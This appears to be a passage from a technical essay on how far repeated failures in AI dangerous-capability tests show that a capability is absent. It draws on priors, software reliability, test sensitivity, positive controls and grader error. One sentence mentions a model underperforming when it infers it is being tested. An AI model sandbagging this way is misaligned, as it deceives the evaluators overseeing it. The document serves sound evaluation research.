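However, evaluators are rarely ignorant in this sense. A prior with π₀ = 0.5 and a uniform continuous part gives a model a 25% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. That is far too low for a task that the developer's previous model did routinely, and probably far too high for one that no model has come close to doing. Haldane used 11/12 instead of one half for his primroses because he could count their chromosomes.

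The choice also depends on how evaluators divide the question. They could ask whether a model can attack computer networks at all, or ask separately about ten kinds of attack. If π₀ is one half for each of the ten and they are independent, the probability that the model can do none of them is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. Someone who claims ignorance about both the broad question and each narrow one is therefore contradicting themselves, unless they think the ten answers are closely linked.

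### Base rates from other sciences

Another approach is to estimate how often the null hypothesis is true in similar cases. *On the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Johnson, Payne and colleagues, 2017) reanalyses a project that repeated 100 psychology experiments. It estimates that more than 90% of the tests psychologists run, including unpublished ones, concern negligible effects. *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) describes markets in which researchers bet on which psychology findings would replicate. It uses the market prices to estimate the probability that each hypothesis was true before its first test. The median was 9%, or a π₀ of about 0.91.

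The prior probability on zero is much higher in genetics. When the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium searched for genetic variants linked to seven common diseases in 2007, it assumed odds of about 100,000 to 1 against any particular variant being linked to a disease.

These base rates differ because researchers choose hypotheses differently. Geneticists scan variants across the whole genome, while psychologists test ideas they have some reason to believe. AI evaluators usually test for a capability because they suspect the model has it or soon will, so the capability may be truly absent in an even smaller share of their tests. The psychology estimates also count negligible effects as null, so they are weak evidence of how often an effect is exactly zero.

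A high π₀ protects against announcing effects that don't exist in psychology, but in a capability test the null hypothesis is the reassuring conclusion, and a π₀ of 0.9 makes it very likely before any testing. With a uniform continuous part, two failures would give a 96% probability that the capability is absent. The early snapshot of Opus 5 that failed both its protein-design runs would pass on that basis.

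### "Possibly perfect" software

Engineers who certify safety-critical software have thought hardest about how to justify a value of π₀ from how a system was made. In their terms, a model with θ = 0 is a program that can never fail.

The idea grew out of work in the early 1990s on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two separate systems for shutting down its reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible that so much code had no faults, so the system was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, argue that an assessor could reasonably give such a backup some probability of being "perfect", meaning that it will never fail critically, however long it runs.

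The probability that a backup system is imperfect is useful because it can be multiplied by the main system's failure rate. If the main system fails on a fraction p of demands and the backup is imperfect with probability q, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most p × q, even if an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. Two ordinary failure rates cannot be multiplied this way, because a demand that is hard for one system is often hard for the other.

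Any actual program is either perfect or not, so Littlewood and Rushby interpret the probability of perfection by treating the program as a random draw from all the programs that the same problem and development process could have produced. The probability is then the share of those programs that are perfect. For a language model, the equivalent would be the share of training runs, using the same recipe but different random choices, that produce a model with θ = 0.

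They have in mind software that is extremely simple, has a formal specification and a mathematical proof that it meets that specification, and has passed every test. Given this evidence, they think the probability of imperfection could credibly be between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, so π₀ would be between 0.99 and 0.9999. They admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) describe two situations in which a π₀ above 0.9 is plausible. In one, the program does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, in a few lines of code that people have checked exhaustively. In the other, the claim covers only one specific kind of failure, which a formal proof excludes. They think most well-known software has a negligible chance of being free of defects.

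Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest getting the prior probability from people who certify aircraft software. They would ask how many of 100 systems that met a given set of requirements might ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw, then check the answers against service records. The equivalent for AI would be to ask how many of 100 models that scored zero on a certain kind of test would ever succeed at the task.

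### Learning from earlier products

Developers often argue that a new product is safe because their earlier ones were. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) turned this argument into a calculation in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*. They suppose that some unknown share of the products from a development process are perfect. Each earlier product that has run without failing is evidence that this share is high.

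In one example, the assessor starts with a 5% doubt that at least 90% of products are perfect and a 10% doubt that at least 99% are. The example assumes that every imperfect product fails once in 1,000 runs. The table gives the worst-case doubt about the 90% claim after a record with no failures.

| Earlier products | Clean runs of each | Total runs | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 5% |
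| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1 million | 10 million | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 0.05% |

Running the same ten products a hundred times longer barely reduces the doubt, because 10,000 clean runs had already shown that each was very probably perfect. The remaining doubt is about whether the next product will be perfect, and only testing more products can reduce it. If imperfect products instead fail only once in a million runs, ten products with 10,000 clean runs each leave the doubt at 4.96%, because imperfect products would usually pass that test too.

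When the assessor specifies very little about the prior, a good record can reduce confidence. In one of Zhao and colleagues' cases, ten clean products raise the doubt from 5% to 5.7%. The clean record rules out processes that make unreliable products, but it also raises the probability of a process that makes many products with rare faults.

Two parties can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same record. Zhao and colleagues imagine a company and a regulator who both look at fifty clean products. The company starts with 5% doubt and is sure that fewer than 1% of products are imperfect but pass the tests. The regulator starts with 10% doubt and thinks that share could be almost 10%. The company's doubt falls to 0.05%, while the regulator's rises to 11%. An AI developer and an outside evaluator could disagree in the same way about how many capable models would score zero.

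### Do these premises hold for a trained model?

The argument from simplicity does not apply to a large language model, which has billions of learned weights. No engineer wrote the part that would carry out a cyberattack or deliberately left it out. *Safe AI* (2022), which applies this kind of reasoning to systems that perceive their surroundings, assumes that everything except the perception unit is possibly perfect and separately estimates the probability that the perception unit is faulty.

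Only narrow claims that a model lacks a capability can be proved. Some limits are built into a model, such as being unable to take in audio. These resemble Bertolino and Strigini's second situation and can justify a π₀ close to 1 for a stated set-up. But nobody has a formal specification of "cannot help to make a pathogen", let alone a proof that a set of weights meets it.

The premise about similar predecessors looks more promising, since a developer may release many models in one product line. Zhao and colleagues say the argument is most convincing when the same team builds products with the same methods under similar conditions, so that the products differ only by accident. AI developers, however, deliberately change the amount of computation, the data and the training methods between models to make the next one better.

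π₀ should also depend on what the developers were trying to achieve. A team that builds a reactor's shutdown system is trying to reduce its failure rate to zero, so evidence that the team is competent supports a high π₀. A team that trains a language model is trying to make it succeed at as many tasks as possible, and skill at writing and debugging code also helps with breaking into computers. Evidence that this team is competent therefore supports a lower π₀ for the claim that the model can't break into computers.

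Work on self-driving cars faces a similar problem when the software or the surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) assumes, with 90% confidence, that a car's new surroundings are no riskier than its old ones. After the car has driven 200 scenarios in the new surroundings without a failure, adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old surroundings raises the worst-case confidence that it is safe enough in the new ones from 84.4% to about 89.9%. More scenarios from the old surroundings would add little. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related methods for reusing evidence after a software update, on the assumption that the update made the car safer. For a dangerous capability, the corresponding assumption would be that the new model is no more capable than the old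 one, even though its developer is trying to make it more capable.

### What a base rate for AI could be built from

Results from other models are one source of evidence. If a stronger model cannot do a task even with good elicitation, a weaker one probably can't either, so π₀ for the weaker model should rise. But if a comparable model succeeds occasionally, there is a serious possibility that the tested model has a small positive success rate too. Sonnet 5 completed no exploits on ExploitBench, but the older Opus 4.8 completed two, so a high π₀ for Sonnet 5 would be hard to defend.

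Evidence about precursor skills can also inform the prior. Suppose a task requires several skills, and evaluators think there is a 60% chance that the model has all of them and, if so, a 50% chance that it can combine them. The chance that the model can do the task is then 30%, so π₀ is 0.7. If separate tests show that it has every skill, π₀ drops to 0.5. In the simulated attack "Doing Life", Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, so if its success rate there is zero, the obstacle is probably near the end. This reasoning works only for skills that every successful route requires, and a model may find a route that the evaluators did not think of.

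The most direct source for this prior would be a record of earlier claims that a model could not do something, and how many of them later turned out to be false. It would have to track separately whether the same model later succeeded with more attempts or better elicitation, and whether a successor model succeeded.

Mathematics provides a small example for a fixed model. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved 2 within a fixed budget and reportedly 5 across all attempts. With other attempts, it therefore solved 3 of the 66 problems it failed within the budget (4.5%). If those attempts used the same set-up, its success rates on the three problems were never zero. If they used a better one, the rates may have been zero in the first set-up, but they would still have been a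 poor guide to what the model could do.

This result puts an upper limit on π₀ but no lower one. At most 63 of the 68 problems, or 93%, can be beyond Astra, but the true share could be as low as zero, because Astra might solve any of those 63 with enough attempts. Each new solution lowers the upper limit, but no number of failures can show that a problem is impossible for Astra. Zhao and colleagues have the same difficulty with earlier software, since they can observe that a program has not failed but not that it is perfect.

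An evaluator who uses such a record also has to avoid counting failures twice. Of the 66 problems Astra failed within the budget, 63 (95%) are still unsolved. That share already reflects the failures, so using 0.95 as π₀ and then multiplying the odds by a Bayes factor for the same failures would overstate the evidence that the capability is absent. The 93% limit avoids this because it covers all 68 problems before any attempts.

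Claims about what a model's successors will be unable to do have a far worse record. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Anyone who predicted from the July 2025 failures that models would still fail the same problems 14 months later would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

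Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in the meantime, so the two scores do not cover exactly the same questions, and some early failures may have come from faulty problems. Developers can also improve models at mathematics unusually easily, because they can check answers automatically and train on similar problems. Models may take longer to become capable of a task that requires months of laboratory work. Even so, the example is a strong reason not to reuse one model's π₀ for the next.

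Astra's success is not a reason to lower π₀ for the models of July 2025, since it does not show that they could have solved the same problems. To learn about fixed models, researchers would have to take old models that scored zero on some task and retest the same weights with current tools. They would also have to choose at random which claims of inability to retest. People publicise the claims that turn out to be false, but they also lose interest in old models once better ones appear, so many false claims may survive because nobody retests them.

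### Working backwards from the conclusion

If nobody can defend a single value of π₀, an evaluator can calculate the smallest value that would support the conclusion and ask whether that value is believable. Statisticians call this reverse-Bayes analysis, and the idea goes back to I. J. Good.

A posterior probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If the failures give a Bayes factor B in favour of zero, the prior odds must be at least 19/B, so

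π₀ ≥ 19/(19 + B).

After thirty failures, B is 31 if the continuous part of the prior is uniform, so π₀ must be at least 0.38. If the continuous part is Beta(0.1, 1), which puts much more probability on small success rates, B is only 1.48 and π₀ must be at least 0.93.

| Failures, no successes | π₀ needed, uniform | π₀ needed, Beta(0.5, 1) | π₀ needed, Beta(0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
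| 30 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

In the last column, running a hundred times as many tests lowers the required π₀ only from 0.93 to 0.90. An evaluator who expects capable models to succeed only rarely must therefore be nearly convinced, before testing, that the model lacks the capability. In the Erdős example, π₀ would barely be high enough, and only if every problem Astra has not solved were completely beyond it.

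Two people can use the calculation to find where they disagree, though not to settle which column is right. A developer who reports a 95% probability of absence after thirty failures must believe either that π₀ is about 0.93 or that a capable model would succeed fairly often. An outside evaluator can ask the developer to justify whichever assumption it made.

### Several capabilities at once

A safety report usually covers many capabilities, and a reader may want to know how probable it is that the model lacks all of them. If each of ten capabilities is absent with probability 0.9, and the ten are independent, the probability that all are absent is

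0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

For the combined claim to reach 90%, each absence would need a probability of about 99%.

Westfall, Johnson and Utts (1997), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Bonferroni Adjustment*, start from the combined claim instead. If the claim that all ten null hypotheses are true gets Jeffreys's prior of one half, and the hypotheses are independent, each one gets a prior of 0.5^(1/10), or 0.933. This avoids the 0.1% prior on the combined claim that results from giving each hypothesis one half. However, an evaluator who adds capabilities to the list has to become more confident that each one is absent, and a longer list is a poor reason to think that a model is less able to write malware. With a hundred capabilities, each would need a prior of 0.993.

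Independence is doubtful, because many capabilities depend on the same general skills. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model lacks some skill that all ten tasks require, such as keeping track of a long plan. If it has the skill, each capability is absent with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Each capability is still absent with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but the probability that all ten are absent is about 80%, compared with 35% if they were independent.

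The shared skill also makes a single success much more alarming. If the model succeeds at one of the ten tasks, it must have the skill, and the probability that it lacks any particular one of the other nine capabilities falls from 90% to 50%. If the capabilities were independent, that probability would stay at 90%.

Ten zero results may also all have the same cause if evaluators use the same poor prompts or tools throughout. Littlewood and Rushby give shared causes of failure in a reactor's two shutdown systems a separate probability. In their example, the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, which contributes 1 in 100,000 to the risk. They add another 1 in 100,000 for mistakes common to both, such as a misunderstanding of what the systems must do, so shared causes make up half of the total.

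An evaluator who does not know how the capabilities are related can still set a lower bound on the probability that all of them are absent, because the probability that at least one is present is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of ten capabilities has a 1% probability of being present, the probability that all ten are absent is at least 90%. At 10% each, the sum is 100%, so the lower bound is zero.

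## What if the test itself makes mistakes?

Under a mixture prior, the probability that a model lacks a capability approaches 1 as failures accumulate. This assumes that a model with the capability sometimes succeeds in the tests, that its attempts are independent, and that graders never mistake a failure for a success. In practice, poor prompts or tools may prevent a capable model from ever succeeding, many attempts may fail for the same reason, and graders make errors.

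### A ceiling that more attempts cannot raise

Test sensitivity (s) is the probability that the test procedure can reveal the capability if the model has it. If s = 0.8, one in five capable models would fail every attempt, however many the evaluators ran, because the set-up lacks something the model needs. Such a model's success rate θ is zero in that set-up but above zero in another that users might find. In this section, π₀ is therefore the prior probability that the model cannot do the task in any set-up users are likely to try.

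Before testing, there are three possibilities:

- The model lacks the capability, with probability π₀. It fails every attempt.
- It has the capability but the test cannot reveal it, with probability (1 − π₀)(1 − s). It also fails every attempt.
- It has the capability and the test can reveal it, with probability (1 − π₀)s. It fails n attempts in a row with probability M, the average over the continuous part of the prior.

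Bayes' rule then gives

P(absent | n failures) = π₀ / (π₀ + (1 − π₀)(1 − s + sM)).

As n grows, M shrinks to zero but 1 − s stays the same. The probability of absence can therefore never pass

π₀ / (π₀ + (1 − π₀)(1 − s)).

With π₀ = 0.5 and s = 0.8, this ceiling is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), which is about 0.83. The Bayes factor in favour of absence cannot exceed 1/(1 − s), or 5.

The table gives the probability of absence for π₀ = 0.5 and a uniform continuous part.

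| Failures, no successes | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.95 | s = 0.99 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.7% | 78.6% | 88.0% | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| 100 | 66.4% | 82.8% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 66.6% | 83.3% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Ceiling | 66.7% | 83.3% | 95.2% | 99.0% | 100% |

After 100 failures, an evaluator who assumes a perfect test gives the model a 1% chance of having the capability. With s = 0.8, that chance is 17%, and another 900 failures barely change it. A test with s = 0.95 would reduce the chance to about 6% after only 100 failures.

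Evaluators can also add a second test, but how much it helps depends on how different it is from the first. Suppose each test misses 20% of capable models. If the two tests miss models independently, both miss only 4%, and the ceiling rises from 83% to 96%. If the second test misses 60% of the models that the first one missed, the ceiling is 89%. If the second test uses the same prompts and tools as the first, it may miss all of those models, in which case the ceiling stays at 83%.

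Solving the ceiling formula for s gives the sensitivity needed to reach a target probability P:

s ≥ 1 − π₀(1 − P) / ((1 − π₀)P).

Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, use this calculation to decide how hard to search for survivors after an attempt to wipe out a pest. To become 95% sure of success, a manager who is already 90% sure needs a search with a 53% chance of finding any survivors. To become 99% sure, the manager needs a search with a 91% chance. An evaluator who starts at π₀ = 0.5 needs s to be about 0.95 to become 95% sure, and one who starts at 0.1 needs 0.994.

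### Toads, tapeworms and polio

Ecologists have a similar problem when a survey finds no sign of a species. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, studied 29 wetlands in Maryland, where volunteers had heard American toads at ten (34%). Let ψ be the probability that toads live at a site, and p the probability of hearing them on one visit if they do. If p is the same on every visit, the probability that T visits all find nothing is

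ψ(1 − p)^T + (1 − ψ).

This is the denominator of the mixture-prior formula, with ψ in place of 1 − π₀ and p in place of the success rate. At the wetlands with toads, volunteers heard them on some visits but not others, and p can be estimated from these mixed records. MacKenzie and colleagues estimated that toads lived at 49% of the sites, which would include about four of the 19 where volunteers heard none. The estimate had a large standard error of 13 percentage points.

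An evaluator who has tested only one model and seen only failures has no record that mixes successes and failures, and so cannot tell whether the model lacks the capability or the test is unlikely to detect it. The evaluator has to learn about the test's sensitivity from other models. Even the toad survey cannot detect a population that never calls, which would look like an empty wetland after any number of visits.

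Epidemiologists checking whether a disease has gone from a country estimate the sensitivity of surveillance by breaking detection into steps. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin and colleagues, 2007) introduced the method. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) applied it to wild polio in Nigeria. For a clinic to detect an infection, the child must become paralysed (about 1 infection in 200), someone must report the case (about 90%), staff must collect usable stool samples, and the laboratory must find the virus (97%). A single infection therefore has less than a 0.5% chance of being detected this way, though Nigeria also tests wastewater.

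Nigeria recorded no wild polio for 23 months from July 2014, and the model gives an 85% probability that the virus was gone by the end of that period. In July 2016, the virus appeared in four patients and four healthy contacts in Borno state. By August 2020, when officials certified that Nigeria had eliminated wild polio, the model's probability was 98%, and no wild virus has appeared since 2016. Two periods in one country are a limited test of the method, but the first estimate did leave a 15% chance that the virus was still present.

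An earlier study, which used data up to March 2015, did worse. It estimated an 84% probability that the virus was gone, and a more than 99% chance that a case would appear by the end of 2015 if it was not. No cases appeared in the rest of 2015, which by those figures should have raised the probability of elimination to at least 99.8%. But the virus was still circulating, so the study probably overestimated how sensitive surveillance was.

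Researchers often combine several kinds of search. *Combining information from surveys of several species* estimates the probability that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway are free of a tapeworm by multiplying the chances that surveys of five host species would each miss it. This is valid only if the surveys miss it independently. For pests, Ramsey and colleagues recommend adding methods such as cameras or tests for traces of DNA, because some surviving animals avoid traps and would not be caught by another month of the same trapping.

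### Testability in software

Software engineers define a program's testability as the probability that a test exposes a fault in it, if it has one. Bertolino and Strigini (1996) show in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that a program can pass effective tests and still probably be faulty. If 200 of 10,000 programs are fault-free and the full series of tests catches 95% of the faulty ones, then the 200 fault-free programs pass along with about 490 faulty ones. A program that passes therefore has only a 29% chance of being fault-free. The ceiling formula gives the same answer with π₀ = 0.02 and s = 0.95.

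Their own formula has no ceiling. If each test has a known probability h of exposing a fault in a faulty program, and P is the prior probability that the program is perfect, then after T passed tests that probability becomes

P / (P + (1 − P)(1 − h)^T).

This rises to 1 because each test is another chance to expose the fault. A second 1996 paper by the same two researchers, *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, replaces the single value h with a range of possible failure rates plus a point mass at zero. It warns that setting a minimum failure rate for faulty programs is a very strong claim, because no later evidence can overturn it. Similarly, an evaluator who assumes that any capable model would succeed in the tests at least once in 1,000 attempts also assumes that s = 1.

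Bertolino and Strigini recommend monitoring a program's internal state during tests, because many errors never reach the output. AI evaluators can do something similar by scoring intermediate steps. Claude Sonnet 5 completed some of ExploitBench's intermediate steps, so its zero on the full task is weaker evidence of inability than a zero from a model that completed none.

### How far does better elicitation move results?

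A capability test's sensitivity depends heavily on elicitation. Evaluators would like to know how common large gains are, such as the one GPT-4 Turbo got from Project Naptime's scaffolding, and when further effort stops helping. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, listed the size of these gains and their diminishing returns as open questions in a 2025 call for research proposals. It also asked which advances in elicitation should prompt evaluators to retest models already in use.

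To measure the effect of elicitation, researchers have to change the elicitation and keep the model the same. Many jumps in benchmark scores come from changes to both. Open Philanthropy cites FrontierMath, on which the best models scored below 2% at its release and OpenAI's o3 later scored 25%. But o3 was a newer model, it used far more computation, and OpenAI ran the test itself and had access to the benchmark, so the two scores do not show how much a better set-up would have helped the earlier models.

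The 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős problems give a rough estimate of sensitivity for one model. Astra has reportedly solved five of the problems, two of them in the fixed-budget run. If that run is the test, the estimate is 40%. The true sensitivity is probably lower, because Astra may be able to solve others. With s = 0.4, failing a problem within the budget multiplies the odds that Astra cannot solve it by at most 1.7, so π₀ = 0.5 rises to no more than 62.5%. Five problems are too few for a reliable figure, and the sensitivity of a cyberattack test could be very different.

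### Positive controls

A positive control is a model that evaluators know has the capability. They test it with the same prompts, tools and grading they use on the model in question, and check whether the test reveals the capability. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their procedures reveal the capability in them.

Mythos 5 and Opus 5 completed many exploits in ExploitBench, which shows that the benchmark can register a success. Their results serve as a rough control and make a technical fault an unlikely explanation for Sonnet 5's zero. No model has completed the simulated attack "Doing Life", so it has no such control, and the failures could also be due to a fault in the simulation.

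Running one control a thousand times gives a precise estimate of that model's success rate, but it is still only one observation about s, which is the share of capable models that the test reveals. Suppose the test reveals the capability in all k controls, and the evaluator starts with a uniform prior on s. By the rule of succession, the chance that the test misses the next capable model is 1/(k + 2). With π₀ = 0.5, the ceiling on the probability of absence is then

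(k + 2)/(k + 3).

That is 75% with one control and 92% with ten. Reaching 99% takes 97 controls, all successful, and the tested model still has to resemble them.

Controls are likely to make s look too high. Evaluators know that a control has the capability because some test revealed it, so a model whose capability escapes every available test cannot be a control. Bertolino and Strigini raise a similar objection to measuring testability by planting faults in a program. The planted faults are usually simple changes to a line or two of code, whereas many failures in large, mature programs come from subtler faults, such as mismatches between modules.

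A control may also be much more capable than the model under test, which can make s look too high. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place models on a single scale of danger and give the tests a detection rate r at each level. If a model's true level is above some threshold, the probability that no test shows it to be above that threshold is e^(−A), where A is the area under r between the threshold and the model's level. Suppose r is a constant 1.6. The tests miss a control one unit above the threshold 20% of the time, so s appears to be 0.8. They miss a model only a quarter of a unit above it 67% of the time, so s for that model is 0.33. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that measuring these detection rates accurately will usually be hard.

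A model may also underperform when it infers that it is being tested. If it does, measuring s on a control that does not underperform in this way will give too high a value.

### Attempts that fail together

Even when a test can reveal a capability, attempts that share a task or a prompt template tend to fail together. They therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent attempts. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Kaur applies to AI safety tests. If n attempts come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same group, the effective sample size is

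n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 attempts are worth about 294 independent ones.

Suppose Sonnet 5 made five attempts at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. All 205 attempts count towards its average success rate on those flaws, but to draw conclusions about other flaws of the same kind, an evaluator has to treat the five attempts at each flaw as a group. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 68, and the 95% upper bound on the success rate rises from 1.5% to 4.3%. More attempts at the same flaws would help only a little, since they can't raise the effective sample size above 41/0.5, or 82, but testing more flaws can.

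The design effect is an approximation, and Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own success rate drawn from a beta distribution. With an average rate of 1% and ρ = 0.5, this model gives a 39% chance of no successes in the 205 attempts, compared with 13% if the attempts were independent. The zero result is then about as strong as evidence against a 1% rate as no successes in 93 independent attempts, so the design effect overcorrects here.

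Reports often omit the figures needed for either calculation. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that for 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The card does not give the total number of harmful responses, though about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful.

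When an expert sends a model a hundred prompts and chooses each one based on the previous answers, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. A second trial requires starting over, for example with a different expert. Still, one good campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign has a 90% chance of getting harmful output from a dangerous model and a 10% chance of getting it from an acceptable one. If the campaign gets no harmful output, the evidence favours "acceptable" by 9 to 1. If a dangerous model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000, about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response would provide as much evidence.

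Kaur multiplies these factors when independent campaigns fail, so three failures favour "acceptable" by 729 to 1. This is right if each campaign has an independent 90% chance of succeeding against a dangerous model. But the 90% could also mean that campaigns always succeed against nine dangerous models in ten and never against the tenth. In that case, the second and third failures would add almost nothing, and the factor would stay at about 9. Evaluators cannot tell these two cases apart by running one campaign against each control, so they have to repeat campaigns on several positive controls.

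### When graders are wrong

The grader, often a program or another AI model, can count a failure as a success or a success as a failure. If it misses half of the real successes at random, the observed success rate is half the true one, and running about twice as many attempts makes up for it. If it never recognises a certain kind of success, more attempts do not help. For example, a model that always exploited flaws other than the ones ExploitGym supplies would always score zero there, so this kind of error lowers s.

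A grader can also mark a failure as a success. One genuine success rules out a rate of exactly zero, but one apparent success may not. Let e be the probability that the grader marks a failed attempt as a success. If the true rate is zero, the probability of exactly one apparent success in 100 attempts is

100 × e × (1 − e)^99.

Suppose a model appears to succeed exactly once in 100 attempts. If its true success rate is zero and the test wrongly marks 0.1% of failures as successes, the probability of this result is about 9%. If the true rate instead comes from the continuous part of the prior, and that part is uniform, every number of successes from 0 to 100 is about equally likely, so the probability is about 1%. The result therefore still favours zero by about 9 to 1. With an error rate of 0.001%, the probability of the result if the true rate is zero falls to about 0.1%, so the result favours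 a nonzero rate by about 10 to 1.

| Grader error rate | One apparent success in 100, uniform continuous part | The same result, Beta(0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 to 1 for zero | 1.5 to 1 for zero |
| 0.1% | 9 to 1 for zero | 1.2 to 1 against zero |
| 0.01% | Even | 7 to 1 against zero |
| 0.001% | 10 to 1 against zero | 61 to 1 against zero |

Beta(0.1, 1) puts most of its weight on low success rates for capable models, so a single success is more likely under it than under the uniform distribution. With a uniform prior for capable models, a single success in n attempts is equally likely whether or not the model has the capability when the grader's error rate is about 1/n². A test with ten times as many attempts therefore needs a grader with a hundredth of the error rate for a single success to be evidence against a true success rate of zero.

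Ecologists also concentrated on missed detections at first. MacKenzie and colleagues assumed that nobody records a species where it is absent. In *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, Miller et al. (2011) noted that such false records had received less attention than missed detections. Nightingale and colleagues also assume no false positives, but they have a reason, because health officials follow up every positive polio result until they have confirmed it.

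Reviewing an apparent success usually takes far less work than proving that a grader is accurate enough. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below 0.001% would require the grader to reject about 300,000 known failures without a mistake. If a human reviewer would wrongly accept only 1% of the grader's false successes, the combined error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.001%. With a uniform continuous part, a success that passes this review shifts the evidence from 9 to 1 in favour of zero to about 10 to 1 against it.

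## What does a trial that finds no significant uplift show?

To test a claim that a model gives no uplift, researchers have to compare how often people succeed with the model and without it, because counting the model's failures doesn't measure its effect on people. The null hypothesis is that the two success rates are equal. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made this comparison in the 153-person laboratory trial mentioned earlier, which they describe as the largest of its kind.

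### The trial and its results

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 used the internet, and the other 77 people used the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Between June and August 2025, participants spent eight weeks working alone, without instruction, on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who scored the work did not know which group it came from.

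The preregistered main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with model access did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions counted as not finishing.

In the table, the risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the success rate without them. P is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the models as the one observed, if they made no difference.

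| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.759 |
| Preliminary task | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | 0.329 |
| First core task (cell culture) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | 0.059 |
| Second core task | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | 0.752 |
| Third core task | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | 0.192 |
| Final task | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | 0.290 |

None of these results is significant at the 5% level. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the models did have a significant effect on cell culture, with 79.7% succeeding compared with 62.5% (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and a Bonferroni correction would require P < 0.0125.

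### What the trial could have detected

Only nine people finished the core tasks. If the models made no difference, there is an 8.6% chance that seven or more of the nine would be in the group with models, and a 1.8% chance that eight or more would be. A 7 to 2 split in favor of that group would therefore still have counted as "no significant uplift", and only a split of 8 to 1 or 9 to 0 could have been significant.

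The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would finish with the internet alone and 40.4% with the models, which would have given it a 90% chance of a significant result (90% power). The experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues estimate that, at the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing and 73% power to detect a tripling.

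A trial with 36% power misses a real doubling of the odds 64% of the time. If there is no effect, the result is non-significant at least 95% of the time. A non-significant result alone therefore favours no effect over a doubling by about 1.5 to 1. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence because the group with models did slightly worse. The counts favour no effect over a doubling by 2.4 to 1 and over a tripling by about 6 to 1.

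Medical researchers have long warned against reading such results as proof of no effect. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling these trials "negative". One trial they cite compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, but the combined results showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

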